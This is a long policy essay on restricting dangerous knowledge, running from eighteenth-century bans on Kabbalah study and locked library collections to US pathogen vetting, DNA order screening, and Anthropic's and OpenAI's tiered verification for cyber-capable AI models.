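Rabbis in eighteenth-century Poland restricted dangerous texts by age. They were concerned about a sect led by Jacob Frank, which had grown out of the following of Sabbatai Zevi, a self-proclaimed messiah of the previous century. Its members broke ordinary religious law, including its sexual prohibitions, in the name of a higher, spiritual Torah. According to *Frank, Jacob, and the Frankists*, a rabbinical assembly in the town of Brody excommunicated them in June 1756, and the Council of the Four Lands, the central body of Polish Jewry, confirmed the decision in September.

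The assembly also restricted the study of Kabbalah, the Jewish mystical tradition from which the sect drew its ideas. It barred anyone under forty from studying the writings of the sixteenth-century mystic Isaac Luria, even those that were certainly his, and anyone under thirty from studying the Zohar, the central work of Kabbalah. In the translation by Yeshivat Har Etzion, an Israeli religious college, the rabbis complained of people who abandoned the Talmud and tried to learn the Torah's deepest secrets before they could read its plain meaning.

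Age therefore stood for years of legal study, which the rabbis expected to protect a reader from error. Neighbours in a small community could easily check a man's age, but it was a rough measure of his learning. A man of forty who had neglected the Talmud was old enough to read Luria, while a brilliant scholar of 25 was too young. Women had little chance of acquiring this learning because communities did not ordinarily teach them Talmud.

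Pardes' *The Tisch* (2017) discusses another Brody proclamation, on who could pray separately according to the kabbalistic rite. The proclamation set a minimum age of thirty but described no procedure for applying. Brody's leaders also considered status, supporting the practice among people of the right spiritual standing and objecting when others took it up.

The rabbis also had trouble separating forbidden texts from permitted ones, since works by Sabbatai Zevi's followers sat on the same shelves as orthodox Kabbalah. *The Allure of Forbidden Knowledge* describes how two rabbis of the period, Ezekiel Landau and Pinhas Katzenellenbogen, responded to these works in opposite ways. Excommunication works only on people who want to stay in the community. Jewish leaders asked the local Catholic bishop to act against the Frankists, but he sided with the sect and had copies of the Talmud burned.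 In 1759 Frank and many of his followers were baptised as Catholics, which put them outside the rabbis' authority.

### Latin as a lock

An author can also build the restriction into the text. In 1886 the psychiatrist Richard von Krafft-Ebing published *Psychopathia Sexualis*, a collection of case histories of sexual behaviour, written for doctors and lawyers. He explained in the preface that he had chosen a scholarly title and technical terms to put off unqualified readers, and had written the most explicit passages in Latin.

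Leaving a passage in Latin restricted who could read it without needing an official to check readers. It cost nothing to run and left no record of who had read what. But it selected readers by their schooling. A lawyer, a priest or a curious pupil at a classical grammar school could read the Latin, while a midwife with years of practical experience probably could not. Since classical schools served mainly boys from better-off families, the restriction excluded most women and most working people, whatever their reason for reading.

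Putting the explicit passages in Latin did not keep *Psychopathia Sexualis* within the professions. The book had gone through a dozen editions by 1903 and had many lay readers. Some recognised themselves in the cases and wrote to Krafft-Ebing with their own histories, which he used in later editions. The German text already gave lay readers most of what they wanted, and the switch into Latin showed anyone with a dictionary which passages were explicit. Translators eventually put those passages into English as well. A single translation removes this kind of barrier for every later reader, and the author cannot restore it.

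### Judging a book by its weakest reader

The English case that set the test for obscenity for nearly a century also concerned a translation from Latin. Henry Scott, a Protestant campaigner in Wolverhampton, sold a pamphlet called *The Confessional Unmasked*, which attacked the questions that Catholic priests put to women in confession. It printed extracts from Latin theological works beside English translations. Magistrates ordered the copies destroyed. Benjamin Hicklin, a local judge, reversed the order because Scott's purpose was honest, but a higher court restored it in 1868.

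Chief Justice Cockburn asked whether the material tended to "deprave and corrupt" people open to such influences, "into whose hands a publication of this sort may fall". Scott's motive did not matter. Nobody had objected to the theologians' Latin while it circulated only among clergy, but Scott was selling the pamphlet to anyone who wanted it, young or old.

The Hicklin test required a court to imagine the most susceptible person likely to come across a work, and then decide whether anyone could sell it. It made no exception for licensed readers. In practice, price and place of sale served as proxies for susceptibility, so an expensive medical book was safer from prosecution than a cheap pamphlet with the same content. In 1877 prosecutors charged Charles Bradlaugh and Annie Besant over a sixpenny edition of a book on contraception that had circulated in England for decades. A jury found against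 them, but they won on appeal because of a fault in the indictment. The publicity helped sell more than 100,000 copies.

The test could also deprive every adult of a book because it might harm a child, an objection that shaped modern law on age restrictions. In 1959 Parliament replaced the test with one based on a work's likely readers, and added a defence for works of literary or scientific value. The old assumptions were still present when Penguin Books was tried the next year over a cheap paperback of *Lady Chatterley's Lover*, and the prosecutor asked the jurors whether they would want their wives or servants to read it. The jury acquitted the publisher.

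### Locked collections

Libraries could keep books that shops could not safely sell, so they needed a way to decide who could see them. Italian libraries had already faced this problem because of the Index. Davies recounts that cataloguers at the Biblioteca Marciana in Venice put banned books in a disordered group labelled "diversi" (miscellaneous) so that nobody would come across them by accident.

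National libraries did much the same with erotica in the nineteenth century. The British Museum kept it in a locked collection called the Private Case, and the national library in Paris called its collection the Enfer, or Hell. Readers had to apply specially and convince senior staff that their purpose was serious. Librarians could judge this only from the applicant's explanation, position and manner, so an established scholar had an advantage over a private reader with the same curiosity.

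Secrecy made the Private Case harder to use than its formal rules suggest. The museum left these books out of its general catalogue until the 1960s, so readers could not request a title, or complain about being refused it, unless they already knew that the library had it. In Paris, the poet Guillaume Apollinaire and two colleagues published a catalogue of the Enfer in 1913, which told the public what the collection held but did not give them access to it. Still, both libraries preserved books that police and embarrassed heirs might otherwise have destroyed.

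### What carries over to other gates

These cases suggest that any broad restriction on useful knowledge will probably soon gain exemptions for professionals. The Church began to loosen its ban within weeks of issuing the first Roman list, because the ban obstructed work it valued. Such exemptions tend to widen as professionals define their own needs, and they give status to the people who get them. A body that restricts knowledge also depends on experts to judge what is dangerous, but those experts, like the professors at Padua, may have little interest in enforcing the restrictions.

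Restrictions on AI are likely to rely on discretion too, because need, maturity and serious purpose are hard to put into a rule. Someone has to judge them, and judges favour applicants they know or whose position they recognise. Enforcement then falls most heavily on people who are already visible. Aldrovandi's books were burned while other scholars kept theirs, but this did not mean that his were more dangerous.

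The comparison is weaker on harm. These restrictions mostly protected orthodoxy or morals, and much of the damage they were meant to prevent was to the reader's own soul or character. Some censors also saw a danger to others. Cardinal Ghislieri defended burning books by comparing them to goods from plague houses, which people destroyed to protect the whole city. But nobody could measure how far spiritual harm spread, while researchers can at least test whether instructions help someone make a pathogen or break into a network. A smuggled copy of Fuchs probably helped its readers' patients. Leaks of a weapon design at the same rate would be far more serious, and nuclear secrecy is a closer precedent for them than the Index.

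The failures of past restrictions also don't prove that restrictions are useless against physical dangers, where delaying a few people might prevent a disaster. A more troubling precedent is that they worked best against people without money, Latin or connections, and worst against educated and determined readers. A church worried about the faith of ordinary people could accept that pattern, but it is a much bigger problem when the aim is to stop skilled attackers.

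## Vetted access to pathogens and sensitive research data

Since 2003 the United States has required biologists to pass an individual background check before handling certain pathogens and toxins. This scheme is a closer precedent for restricted AI than a licence to read a forbidden book, because the danger is physical. Scientists and governments have also tried to limit who receives research findings, genetic records and made-to-order DNA, but they have found information much harder to control than physical samples.

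### Licensing people to handle pathogens

In 1995 an Ohio man with ties to a white supremacist group bought plague bacteria from a commercial supplier by ordering on laboratory letterhead. Congress responded with rules on shipping dangerous agents, but laboratories that only kept them did not have to register. After someone mailed anthrax to politicians and journalists in 2001, Congress barred certain people from possessing these agents and made registration compulsory.

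The law applies to the pathogens and toxins listed in the Federal Select Agent Program's *HHS and USDA Select Agents and Toxins* (2025), which has 63 entries, including smallpox, the Ebola viruses, ricin and diseases of animals and crops. Those that pose the greatest risk if misused belong to Tier 1, which carries extra duties. Officials revise the list as they reassess the risks. According to the program's *Changes to the Select Agent and Toxin List*, in January 2025 they removed five agents, including three *Brucella* bacteria that many laboratories had registered, and moved the Nipah virus up to Tier 1.

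An institution needs a certificate to hold anything on the list. Under the federal rule, eCFR's *Registration and related security risk assessments*, the certificate covers specific agents and activities at one location and lasts at most three years. The institution must appoint a Responsible Official, who answers for compliance and must get approval before changing anything on the certificate.

Each person who could get hold of an agent then needs separate approval, following the steps in the program's *Security Risk Assessments*. The Responsible Official submits the person's name and passes on an identifying number from the government. The applicant fills in a form, the official signs it, and the institution sends it to the FBI with two sets of fingerprints. The FBI's *Bioterrorism Risk Assessment Group (BRAG) Security Risk Assessment (SRA) Overview* (2024) describes searches of criminal,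 immigration, terrorism and court records, as well as mental health records from the military and veterans' departments. The FBI reports what it finds, and the health or agriculture department grants or denies access.

The law excludes anyone who:

- faces charges for, or has a conviction for, a crime that carries more than a year in prison
- is a fugitive from justice
- uses illegal drugs, which includes marijuana within the past year even where state law allows it
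- is in the country unlawfully
- has a court finding of mental incapacity or a past commitment to a mental institution
- is a citizen of a country that the US designates as a sponsor of terrorism, unless they have permanent residence, or works for such a government
- has a dishonourable discharge from the armed forces
- belongs to or acts for a terrorist organisation

The government may also refuse people whom a federal agency reasonably suspects of terrorism, links to violent groups or work for a foreign power. None of these grounds concerns scientific competence or the purpose of the research. The institution vouches that the person needs access when it submits the name.

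Approval lasts up to three years, and the FBI receives an alert if an approved person is arrested during that time. According to the program's *FAQ*, a second institution can add an already approved person without a new assessment. People who lose access can appeal in writing within 180 days but stay excluded during the appeal. Cleaners and visitors without approval can enter if an approved person escorts them and keeps them away from the agents.

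In 2024 the Federal Select Agent Program had 230 registered institutions and 8,902 people with active assessments, and it denied access to 18 people. That July the FBI reported higher totals of 264 institutions and 10,736 people under continuous monitoring, perhaps because it counts active cases differently. The FBI had completed 88,536 assessments since the start and found 500 people ineligible, or about 0.6%.

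That low rate is hard to interpret. Employers screen their staff first, and people who know they would fail have little reason to apply, so the rule may deter more people than it rejects. But the 500 include people with an old conviction or a marijuana habit, and nobody knows how many of the 500, if any, would have misused a pathogen.

Inspectors made 196 visits in 2024. CDC's *Enforcement of Select Agent and Toxin Regulations* lists fines of up to $250,000 per violation for an individual and $500,000 for an institution, and up to five years in prison for serious cases. According to a 2019 report to the U.S. Congress, an excluded person who possesses a listed agent faces up to ten years in prison. In 2024, the program revoked or suspended no registrations but referred 14 security matters to the FBI. It received nine reports of losses and none of theft. The laboratory recovered one of the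 lost items, and the other eight reports were due to errors in the records.

These figures cover only laboratories known to the government. *Centers for Disease Control and Prevention Proposes Enhanced Reporting*, a secondary account of a federal notice, reports that select agents have turned up in unregistered facilities at least 100 times since 2003. In 2014, for example, staff clearing a storeroom on a government campus in Maryland found vials of smallpox virus that had sat there for decades.

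### The anthrax letters

The letters that led to this system killed five people and made 17 others ill. The FBI spent years investigating Steven Hatfill, a former army researcher, and the government later paid him about $5.8 million to settle a lawsuit. In 2008 the FBI named a different man, Bruce Ivins, who had worked on anthrax vaccines for decades at the army's infectious disease institute in Maryland. Ivins killed himself before prosecutors could charge him, so the case never went to trial.

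The FBI's scientific evidence was that the posted spores shared rare genetic variants with those in a flask that Ivins kept. Investigators also noted that he had worked unusually late in his laboratory shortly before the postings. In 2011 a committee of the National Research Council found the genetic evidence consistent with the flask as the source, but concluded that the science alone could not establish where the spores came from. In 2014 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies, criticised how the FBI had validated its genetic tests. More than 100 people had access to the flask or to samples from it, and some of Ivins's colleagues doubted that he could have made so much dry powder unnoticed. The Justice Department has stood by its conclusion.

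The FBI did not yet check individual scientists when the anthrax letters were sent in 2001, so the letters don't show that the check failed. But if Ivins sent them, as the FBI concluded, he would probably have passed. He had no criminal record, and he kept working at the institute for years after the checks began. A panel of psychiatrists and other experts who later read his sealed medical records concluded that his history should have kept him from working with agents such as anthrax. The legal test covers only psychiatric commitments and court findings, and Ivins had sought treatment voluntarily.

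If the FBI was wrong, someone else who could get the same strain went undetected, and that gives hardly any more reason to trust searches of official records.

Since 2012, laboratories with Tier 1 agents have had to assess their own staff's suitability and keep watching for worrying behaviour. Supervisors and colleagues may notice behaviour that never reaches a database. They may also miss a person who hides distress because admitting it could end their career. A rule that counts treatment against staff gives them a reason to avoid treatment. More fundamentally, years of approved work with anthrax gave scientists like Ivins the skill and material an attacker would need.

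### The bird flu papers

In 2011 two research teams altered the H5N1 bird flu virus so that it could spread through the air between ferrets, which catch flu much as people do. H5N1 had killed more than half of the people with confirmed infections, but it rarely spread between people. Ron Fouchier of Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam sent his paper to *Science*, and Yoshihiro Kawaoka of the University of Wisconsin sent his to *Nature*. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH), the government's main funder of medical research, had paid for both studies.

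The NIH asked its advisers, the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), to review the manuscripts. In December 2011 the board recommended that the journals publish the general conclusions and leave out the methods and other details that would let someone repeat the work. It had never before advised scientists to withhold results. According to CIDRAP's *NSABB reverses recommendation on H5N1 studies*, the advice was not binding, but the NIH agreed with it and both journals held the papers back.

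Everyone involved wanted at least some people to have the details. Public health laboratories could use them to look for dangerous mutations in wild viruses, and vaccine makers might need them too. Scientific American's *Research on Highly Contagious Avian Flu Now Likely to Be Published* reported that the journals had agreed in principle to remove the details from the papers if the US government created a way to get them to people who needed them. The government began work on a mechanism but never produced one.

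American law made it hard to share the details only with approved scientists. Anyone can request documents that a federal agency holds, and no exemption clearly covered unclassified flu research. Export rules exempt research that scientists publish openly, so withholding the details could have meant that scientists needed a licence to send them to a foreign laboratory. Somebody would also have had to decide who qualified. The countries with the most human cases, such as Indonesia and Egypt, had a strong claim to the findings, and Fouchier had started from an Indonesian virus. But the details would have been hard to keep secret if every laboratory that monitored bird flu received them. Fouchier had already described his results at a conference in Malta, and reviewers and colleagues had seen the manuscripts.

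A World Health Organization meeting in February 2012, attended mostly by flu specialists, favoured publishing both papers in full after a delay. The NSABB met again on 29 and 30 March to consider revised versions. Its *Findings and Recommendations* (2012) records a unanimous vote to publish Kawaoka's paper in full. The board voted 12 to 6 to publish the data, methods and conclusions of Fouchier's paper after further revision.

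The NIH explained that the board had seen clearer manuscripts, unpublished data on the spread of the virus and security information, and had found the work directly useful to flu monitoring. Fouchier had also made clear that, contrary to early press coverage, ferrets infected through the air did not die. Michael Osterholm, a board member, complained in a letter to the NIH that the meeting's agenda had been slanted towards publication. The new evidence may have justified the change, but the board's options had also narrowed. In December it had expected approved scientists to still get the redacted details, but by March redacting the papers would have kept the details from those scientists too.

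The Dutch government then required Fouchier to get an export licence before he sent his revised paper to *Science*, because European rules restrict sending technical information about listed pathogens abroad. He objected that the rules exempt basic research, but he applied and got the licence in April. *Nature* published Kawaoka's paper in May 2012, and *Science* published Fouchier's in June. Erasmus Medical Center went to court over the licence and lost in 2013. Two years later an appeal court set that judgment aside because the centre already had its licence and so no longer had a stake in the case. The ruling left open whether a government can demand a licence for a scientific paper.

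### Genetic records behind a committee

The NIH has been more successful at limiting access to the genetic and medical records of research volunteers. Its Database of Genotypes and Phenotypes (dbGaP) provides these records only to approved scientists, mainly to protect the volunteers, whose DNA could reveal who they are and which diseases they may develop.

A researcher applies for named datasets and describes the planned study. A data access committee of government staff decides whether the study fits what the volunteers agreed to. dbGaP divides the volunteers into consent groups, each with its own limits, so that data from someone who volunteered for cancer research is not used in an unrelated project. The researcher's institution also signs the NIH agreement on how the data may be used, so the NIH can hold the institution responsible and the institution has a reason to supervise its staff.

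Approved users and the NIH have made mistakes. In 2009 Yale researchers withdrew a published paper on addiction because they had used dbGaP data before an embargo ended. The NIH log of incidents up to 2018 includes a software error that let an approved user download a dataset without permission. The NIH had the user destroy the file and every analysis based on it, then audited its system. That was probably enough if the user was honest and had made no other copy, but the NIH would have had no way to find copies kept by a dishonest user.

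A dataset's danger can also become clear only after its release. The NIH used to publish summary statistics from genetic studies openly, assuming that pooled figures could not expose anyone. In 2008 researchers showed that someone who already had a person's DNA profile could tell whether that person was in the pool. The NIH moved the statistics behind its access controls within days but could not recall files people had already downloaded. Ten years later it judged the risk small enough to reopen access to most of the statistics.

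Security has since become much stricter. COGR's *Summary on Updates to NIH GDS Policy* (2024), written for research universities, notes that people who build software tools on the data must report violations within 24 hours of learning about them. Wake Forest CTSI's *Important Update on NIH Data Access and Security Compliance* (2025) reports that a research institute at Wake Forest University suspended its scientists' access in October 2025. The scientists had done nothing wrong, but the institute was still working to meet a federal standard with 110 security controls.

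### Checking who orders DNA

Companies make DNA to order from sequences that customers send them. Screening these orders could stop someone who already has dangerous information from obtaining the physical DNA. In 2009 several large manufacturers formed the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, whose members compare each order with known pathogens and toxins and check the customer.

For an ordinary order, a company confirms the customer's identity and checks for warning signs, such as an unexplained request for secrecy. If the ordered sequence matches something dangerous, the company asks about the customer's institution and the intended use, and it may ask for proof that a safety committee has approved the work. It can refuse the order or contact the FBI. An order from an established virology laboratory may therefore go through when the same order from a private address would not.

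American rules leave much of the screening of DNA orders to the companies that fill them. Federal guidance since 2010 has been voluntary. A company that screens carefully bears the cost and may lose customers to one that asks fewer questions. A 2024 framework tried to make screening more common by requiring federally funded scientists to buy from companies that do it. In May 2025 President Trump ordered officials to revise or replace that framework.

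Tests have found large gaps in DNA suppliers' screening. In 2006 a *Guardian* reporter received a short, harmless piece of smallpox DNA at a home address in London. Researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology later ordered disguised fragments of the 1918 pandemic flu virus from 38 suppliers, and 36 sent them. Microsoft researchers reported in 2025 that AI tools could redesign toxins so that screening software often missed them. Suppliers improved the software, but some designs still got through. As software becomes less able to recognise dangerous sequences, checking the customer matters more. A patient buyer can also split an order among companies that do not share information about their orders.

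### Grading data that could train AI

Several recent proposals would restrict biological data because AI models could learn from them. Bloomfield and colleagues (2026), in *Biological data governance in an age of AI*, ask governments and research funders to control a narrow set of pathogen data and leave almost everything else open. They propose five Biosecurity Data Levels, from 0 to 4, modelled on laboratory biosafety levels. Data are graded by how much they would probably add to a model's dangerous abilities, and higher levels have stricter access. A dataset would not be placed in a high level just because it involves a well-known pathogen. The most sensitive data connect a virus's genes to traits such as how easily it spreads.

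The scheme would restrict about 1% of biological data, according to *Bioinfohazards*, an episode of the Cognitive Revolution podcast with Jassi Pannu, who helped design the scheme. The episode also gives the best evidence for trying it. The developers of two families of biological models, Evo and ESM, left viruses that infect humans and other sensitive data out of training. This made the models much worse at dangerous tasks, but they stayed good at useful ones. Other researchers have since restored some of Evo 2's missing ability by training it further on human viruses, whose sequences are freely available. Leaving data out of one model therefore gives limited protection unless the data are hard to get elsewhere.

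The boundaries between the levels are still hypotheses, since nobody has measured how much each type of data contributes to a dangerous ability. The controls could also slow the response to an outbreak. *Would data access controls have slowed the COVID-19 response?* (2026) praises the scheme but suggests that, had it been in place, it might have covered much of the early data on the new virus. Chinese scientists released the first genome on 11 January 2020, and Moderna had settled on its vaccine design two days later. Waiting a week for a committee to approve each laboratory would have taken longer than designing the vaccine. Any such scheme would need an emergency exemption and someone with the authority to use it at the start of an outbreak, when the evidence is poorest.

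NTI's *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (2026) proposes similar conditions for the AI tools themselves. It bases access on each tool's risk and gives criteria for deciding whether a user is legitimate. The two approaches complement each other, because restricting a tool does little if anyone can train a substitute from open data.

### Counting vials and copying files

A laboratory can lock up a vial, record who opens the freezer and notice if the vial disappears. Copying a file is harder to notice because the original stays in place. The risk of a leak also grows with each person given access. If 1,000 approved people each had an independent one-in-a-thousand chance of leaking a file, the chance of at least one leak would be about 63%.

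Pathogens are hard to track by inventory because they multiply. Counting vials cannot show whether someone has taken a few cells from one and grown more. Whoever made the anthrax powder needed only a small sample. Toxins cannot multiply, so the law can exempt small amounts. The limit for one group, the conotoxins, rose from 100 to 200 milligrams in 2025. Such a limit would not make sense for a living virus, or for the H5N1 findings, whose key mutations a reader could have written on a slip of paper.

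The 1918 flu virus shows that restricting a material can still be useful when the information about it is public. Scientists published the virus's full genome in 2005, but a laboratory must still register to hold the reconstructed virus. Making a live virus from the genome takes DNA, equipment and practical skill. If AI systems supply more of the skill, protection will depend more on the companies that sell the DNA.

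Some data managers try to control information as they would a physical material. FedTech's *Why Agencies Handling Genomic Data Need Identity-Focused Access Governance* (2026) recommends controlled computing environments in which researchers analyse genetic data without downloading it. Hosted AI models similarly let people use a model without downloading its weights. Such interfaces make it difficult to extract a large dataset or a set of model weights, but users can easily copy a short answer from their screen.

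## Proving identity and professional standing to an AI developer

AI developers cannot search police and court records as the FBI does for biologists who handle dangerous pathogens, so they judge applicants mainly on documents the applicants supply. Anthropic and OpenAI both use an outside company, Persona, to check identities. Each developer runs a tiered programme for cybersecurity and a separate one for the life sciences.

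### What a check can establish

Someone who applies for restricted cybersecurity tools claims that they are who they say they are, that they have certain training or a certain job, that the owners of the systems they test have agreed to the testing, and that they mean no harm. Good evidence for one of these claims can be nearly useless for the others. The table sorts the evidence that Anthropic and OpenAI ask for by the claim it supports.

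| Claim | Evidence | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | Government photo ID, live selfie, business registration number | What the person can do and why they want access |
| Training or role | Security certificates, accreditation of a testing firm, published research | Whom the person will work for next |
| Permission to test a system | The applicant's own confirmation, a past contract, a client reference | Whether the owner has agreed to the next test |
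| Intention | Description of the work, employer's background checks, history of reporting flaws | What the person will do once approved |

Identity is the easiest claim to check. According to Anthropic's *Identity verification*, the company rejects photocopies, scans, digital driving licences and temporary paper documents. It also rejects student cards and employee badges, which might show someone's role but are poor proof of identity. Persona keeps the ID and the selfie, so they are not on Anthropic's own systems. The selfie makes a stolen passport harder to use, but it can't show who will be using the account a month later.

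Permission is much harder to check than a certificate, which can be valid for years. Each job needs its own consent from the client, covering particular systems for a limited time. To verify that consent, a developer would have to see each contract and contact each client. Anthropic's guide for applicants, *Cyber Verification Program*, instead asks in-house testing teams at companies and governments to confirm that someone with authority over the systems approves each test in advance. OpenAI leaves it to users to stay within the approved scope, so both companies largely rely on the applicant's word that the owner has consented.

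A person's record gives some evidence of their intentions. The CVE list, a public catalogue of known software flaws, often credits the people who reported them. A credit shows that someone found a flaw and disclosed it, as a defender would, but not whether they kept another flaw for themselves.

### From chosen partners to applicants

Anthropic at first avoided many of these difficulties by choosing the users itself. On 7 April 2026 it launched Project Glasswing, which gave selected organisations its unreleased Mythos Preview model to find and repair flaws in their software. The partners included some of the world's largest technology companies (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic is giving companies, including Amazon, Apple, and Microsoft, access*). Anthropic started with roughly 50 organisations and announced about 150 more in June (Anthropic, 2026, *Expanding Project Glasswing*).

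A developer doesn't need a selfie to verify the identity of a partner as well known as Microsoft. Selecting partners also let Anthropic begin with software that many other people depend on. The partners found at least 129,000 verified vulnerabilities between April and July, according to CNA's *Anthropic opens its most powerful AI models to more security teams*. That figure comes from Anthropic's survey of a limited number of partners, and the company thinks it is a large undercount. It suggests that the first partners had many vulnerabilities to find, though a different group might have found as many. However, selection reaches only organisations the developer has already thought of or heard from.

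Alongside Glasswing, Anthropic ran a programme that anyone doing legitimate security work could apply to. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (August 2026) describes how the programme relaxed safeguards on Opus and Sonnet models, while access to Mythos remained limited to the Glasswing partners.

Anthropic merged Glasswing and the Cyber Verification Program on 6 October. Its *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) announced three tiers, all of which include Mythos. Existing Glasswing members moved into the highest tier and did not need new approval for the models they already used, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic loosens Claude’s cyber restrictions for verified defenders* (2026). Newcomers to that tier have to apply.

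### Anthropic's three tiers

An applicant's tier depends on the kind of work they do. Penetration testers try to break into a system with its owner's permission and report how they did it. A red team does much the same while imitating a particular attacker, and large organisations often employ their own.

| | Defense Access | Red Team Access | Specialized Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work | Responding to incidents, analysing malicious software, confirming vulnerabilities | Authorised penetration testing, red teaming, writing exploits | Authorised attacks on critical systems such as power grids |
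| Who may apply | Organisations and individuals | Organisations only | Organisations only |
| Approved users | No default limit | Up to 75 | Up to 25 |
| Target for a decision | Two days | Two weeks, currently longer because of demand | None |

Applicants for Defense Access verify their identity or their business, describe their security work and accept the terms. Organisations also declare that they have basic account security. Anthropic asks for no professional certificate at this level. Because there is no default limit on users, a company can give access to many employees whom Anthropic has never checked. On a Team plan, a subscription for small groups, every user gets access automatically.

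Red Team Access requires different evidence of professional standing from different types of applicant. A company with its own red team first has to show that it takes security seriously, using the cybersecurity section of its annual report, a current certificate from an outside security audit, or a programme that has, for at least a year, paid outsiders who report flaws. It then names the team and its leader, gives the team's approximate size and confirms that each test has prior approval.

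The company must also show what the team can do. It can provide members' certificates, public research or a redacted report of an internal test. Anthropic's examples of certificates include the OSCP, which candidates earn by breaking into practice machines in an exam; the GPEN; and CREST Registered Tester, a status awarded by an accreditation body for security testing. A government red team provides the same evidence about its members and authorisation but does not have to document a wider security programme.

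Anthropic prefers evidence that it can check independently, such as an entry in a public register or a certification body's directory, and warns that a LinkedIn profile or a screenshot usually isn't enough. This is sensible because a dishonest applicant controls their own profile but would have to deceive someone else to get into the directory. The name on the evidence also has to match the person or organisation under review, which makes it harder to pass off a colleague's credentials as one's own.

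Specialized Access is for attack tests on systems whose failure could affect people's lives or the markets. Operating a power grid does not qualify a company for it, and Anthropic directs most grid operators to Defense Access. Applicants must show that they have authority to test these systems and list the work they cannot do with Red Team Access. Anthropic reviews each application with the US government. Officials may know things about an applicant that Anthropic cannot discover. The published rules do not specify what the officials examine or whether they can veto an application.

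An earlier October version of Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* lists reasons for refusal that have little to do with the applicant's conduct, so even an honest and competent organisation can be turned down. Anthropic considers whether a government could compel the organisation to hand over its access, and whether someone else might end up with the capabilities. It is also more cautious about firms that mainly serve military, intelligence or law enforcement customers, although government red teams can apply in their own right.

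Anyone Anthropic rejects keeps whatever lower tier they have and can apply again after seven days. The short wait helps people who sent the wrong document. It could also help a dishonest applicant learn by trial and error what gets through, unless reviewers compare each application with earlier ones.

### A two-person testing firm

Two hypothetical penetration testers set up a company eighteen months ago to test the websites of local businesses. One has an OSCP certificate and the other a CREST registration. They want Claude to write exploits during tests, so they need Red Team Access.

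Their first obstacle is the subscription. A firm this small might well have a Pro or Team plan, but those qualify only for Defense Access. To apply for the higher tier, Red Team Access, the partners need an Enterprise plan or an account on Claude Console, Anthropic's service for developers. One of them then applies as a business, giving the company's legal name, address and registration number as well as their own photo ID. If they chose individual verification by mistake, they could not get Red Team Access.

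They also have to declare that the company has certain security controls, including company-controlled devices and background checks on staff. Here the two partners are vouching for each other, whereas in a large firm a personnel department would do the checks.

For proof of standing, a testing firm needs only one of these items, in its own name:

- authority to assign numbers in the CVE list
- full membership of FIRST, an international association of incident response teams
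- a recent credit in the CVE list
- a recognised accreditation for testing firms, such as CREST's, the British government's CHECK scheme or the American government's scheme for assessors of cloud services

The partners are unlikely to have the memberships or accreditations. One of them may have a CVE credit from an earlier job, but it doesn't count because it is in that person's name or a former employer's.

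Anthropic has another route for smaller firms, which must meet four conditions. The business registration must be at least a year old, and there must be public information about the firm's testing services. At least two testers must hold certificates. The firm also needs a client reference, a redacted test report or a redacted statement of work (the document setting out what a client has hired it to do) from the past twelve months. The imaginary firm meets all four conditions, but it would fail if one partner's certificate were missing or if the partners had founded the company ten months ago. A tester working alone could not use this route.

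A single recent CVE credit in the firm's name would replace the whole list. This standard is lenient, since reported flaws range from trivial to severe. A credit is also likely to become weaker evidence of skill as AI models make flaws easier to find.

Meeting the criteria does not guarantee approval. While the partners wait, they get Defense Access if they qualify for it. But neither tier alone covers the client work they are paid for, because standard approval covers only a company's own systems and independent research, such as searching for flaws in return for a bounty. Client work needs a separate application, which the firm can make once Anthropic has approved it for a tier. Anthropic aims to decide in about one week.

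The partners would register their testing as a managed service. They would explain how it works, who operates Claude and what clients receive, and name a security contact and a company officer to take responsibility. Only the firm's staff may use Claude, and clients may receive only finished work that the staff have reviewed. A penetration test fits these rules well because the client is paying for a report. The firm would need another approval to offer a second service. Using Claude for clients without approval is grounds for removal from the programme.

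The other rules for outside customers depend on how directly they can use the model. A constrained product, such as a tool that runs Claude for one defensive task, may produce results for customers but must not let them direct the model or see its raw output. Anthropic accepts applications for such products only at the Defense level. It does not yet accept applications for products that let customers write their own prompts.

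By the end, Anthropic would have good evidence that the applicant is who they claim to be and that both partners once passed a demanding exam. It would also know of at least one recent client, if the document was genuine, but would have no evidence that the next client had agreed to a test.

A patient criminal group could meet the same conditions. American prosecutors said in 2018 that FIN7, a gang that stole payment card data, had used a sham security company called Combi Security to recruit hackers. A similar front would need a year of registration, two certified testers and a plausible contract. Those requirements would stop opportunists and slow others down, but a well-funded group could afford them. Redaction makes the contract easier to forge, so a reference from a client Anthropic can call is better evidence.

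### OpenAI's Daybreak

OpenAI began Trusted Access for Cyber as a pilot in February 2026 and now calls it Daybreak. In June OpenAI offered approved defenders fewer restrictions on its general model GPT-5.5 and considered a smaller group for the specialised model GPT-5.5-Cyber. The Stack's *OpenAI rolls out new access levels for members* reported the launch of the present tiers in August. Daybreak Blue is for defensive work such as analysing malware and checking repairs. Daybreak Red is for authorised attacks and vulnerability research, and includes specialised models. The most capable of these, GPT-6 Cyber, requires additional approval.

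Individuals can apply only for the Blue tier. They must be adults with a paid plan and a physical security key, which they set up before the identity check begins. The Red tier is for businesses and other organisations, though OpenAI has made exceptions for some individuals.

For organisations, any user can start an application, but an administrator has to approve and submit it. According to OpenAI's *Enterprise Daybreak onboarding*, Persona then contacts the organisation for a "Know Your Business" check, the corporate equivalent of a bank's identity check on a customer. After that, OpenAI does its own eligibility and suitability checks and decides whether the organisation can have Blue, Red or both. Government bodies have a separate application.

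OpenAI is less specific than Anthropic about what it takes to qualify, and its Daybreak pages have no list of certificates and memberships comparable to Anthropic's. It may ask about an organisation's cybersecurity capabilities and planned work, and it weighs identity, trust, risk, intended use and the applicant's ability to strengthen cybersecurity more widely. The last criterion probably favours applicants who protect many other people. OpenAI says that a commercial contract alone does not guarantee access.

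Applicants can use Anthropic's list to prepare, but dishonest ones can also use it to learn what they need to acquire. OpenAI's broader factors are harder to game, and a reviewer could accept a gifted tester with no certificate. But OpenAI's applicants cannot easily tell whether they have a chance, or whether the company treats similar cases alike.

OpenAI's rules leave it unclear whether the two-person firm could use Red for client work. Red covers authorised penetration testing, including tests of systems that users do not own, if they have explicit permission. Yet OpenAI restricts Daybreak to internal security work and excludes "externally offered security services", which are the firm's whole business. The company directs organisations with outward-facing work to a separate Daybreak Partner Program. The firm would need a clear answer from OpenAI before using Red for a client.

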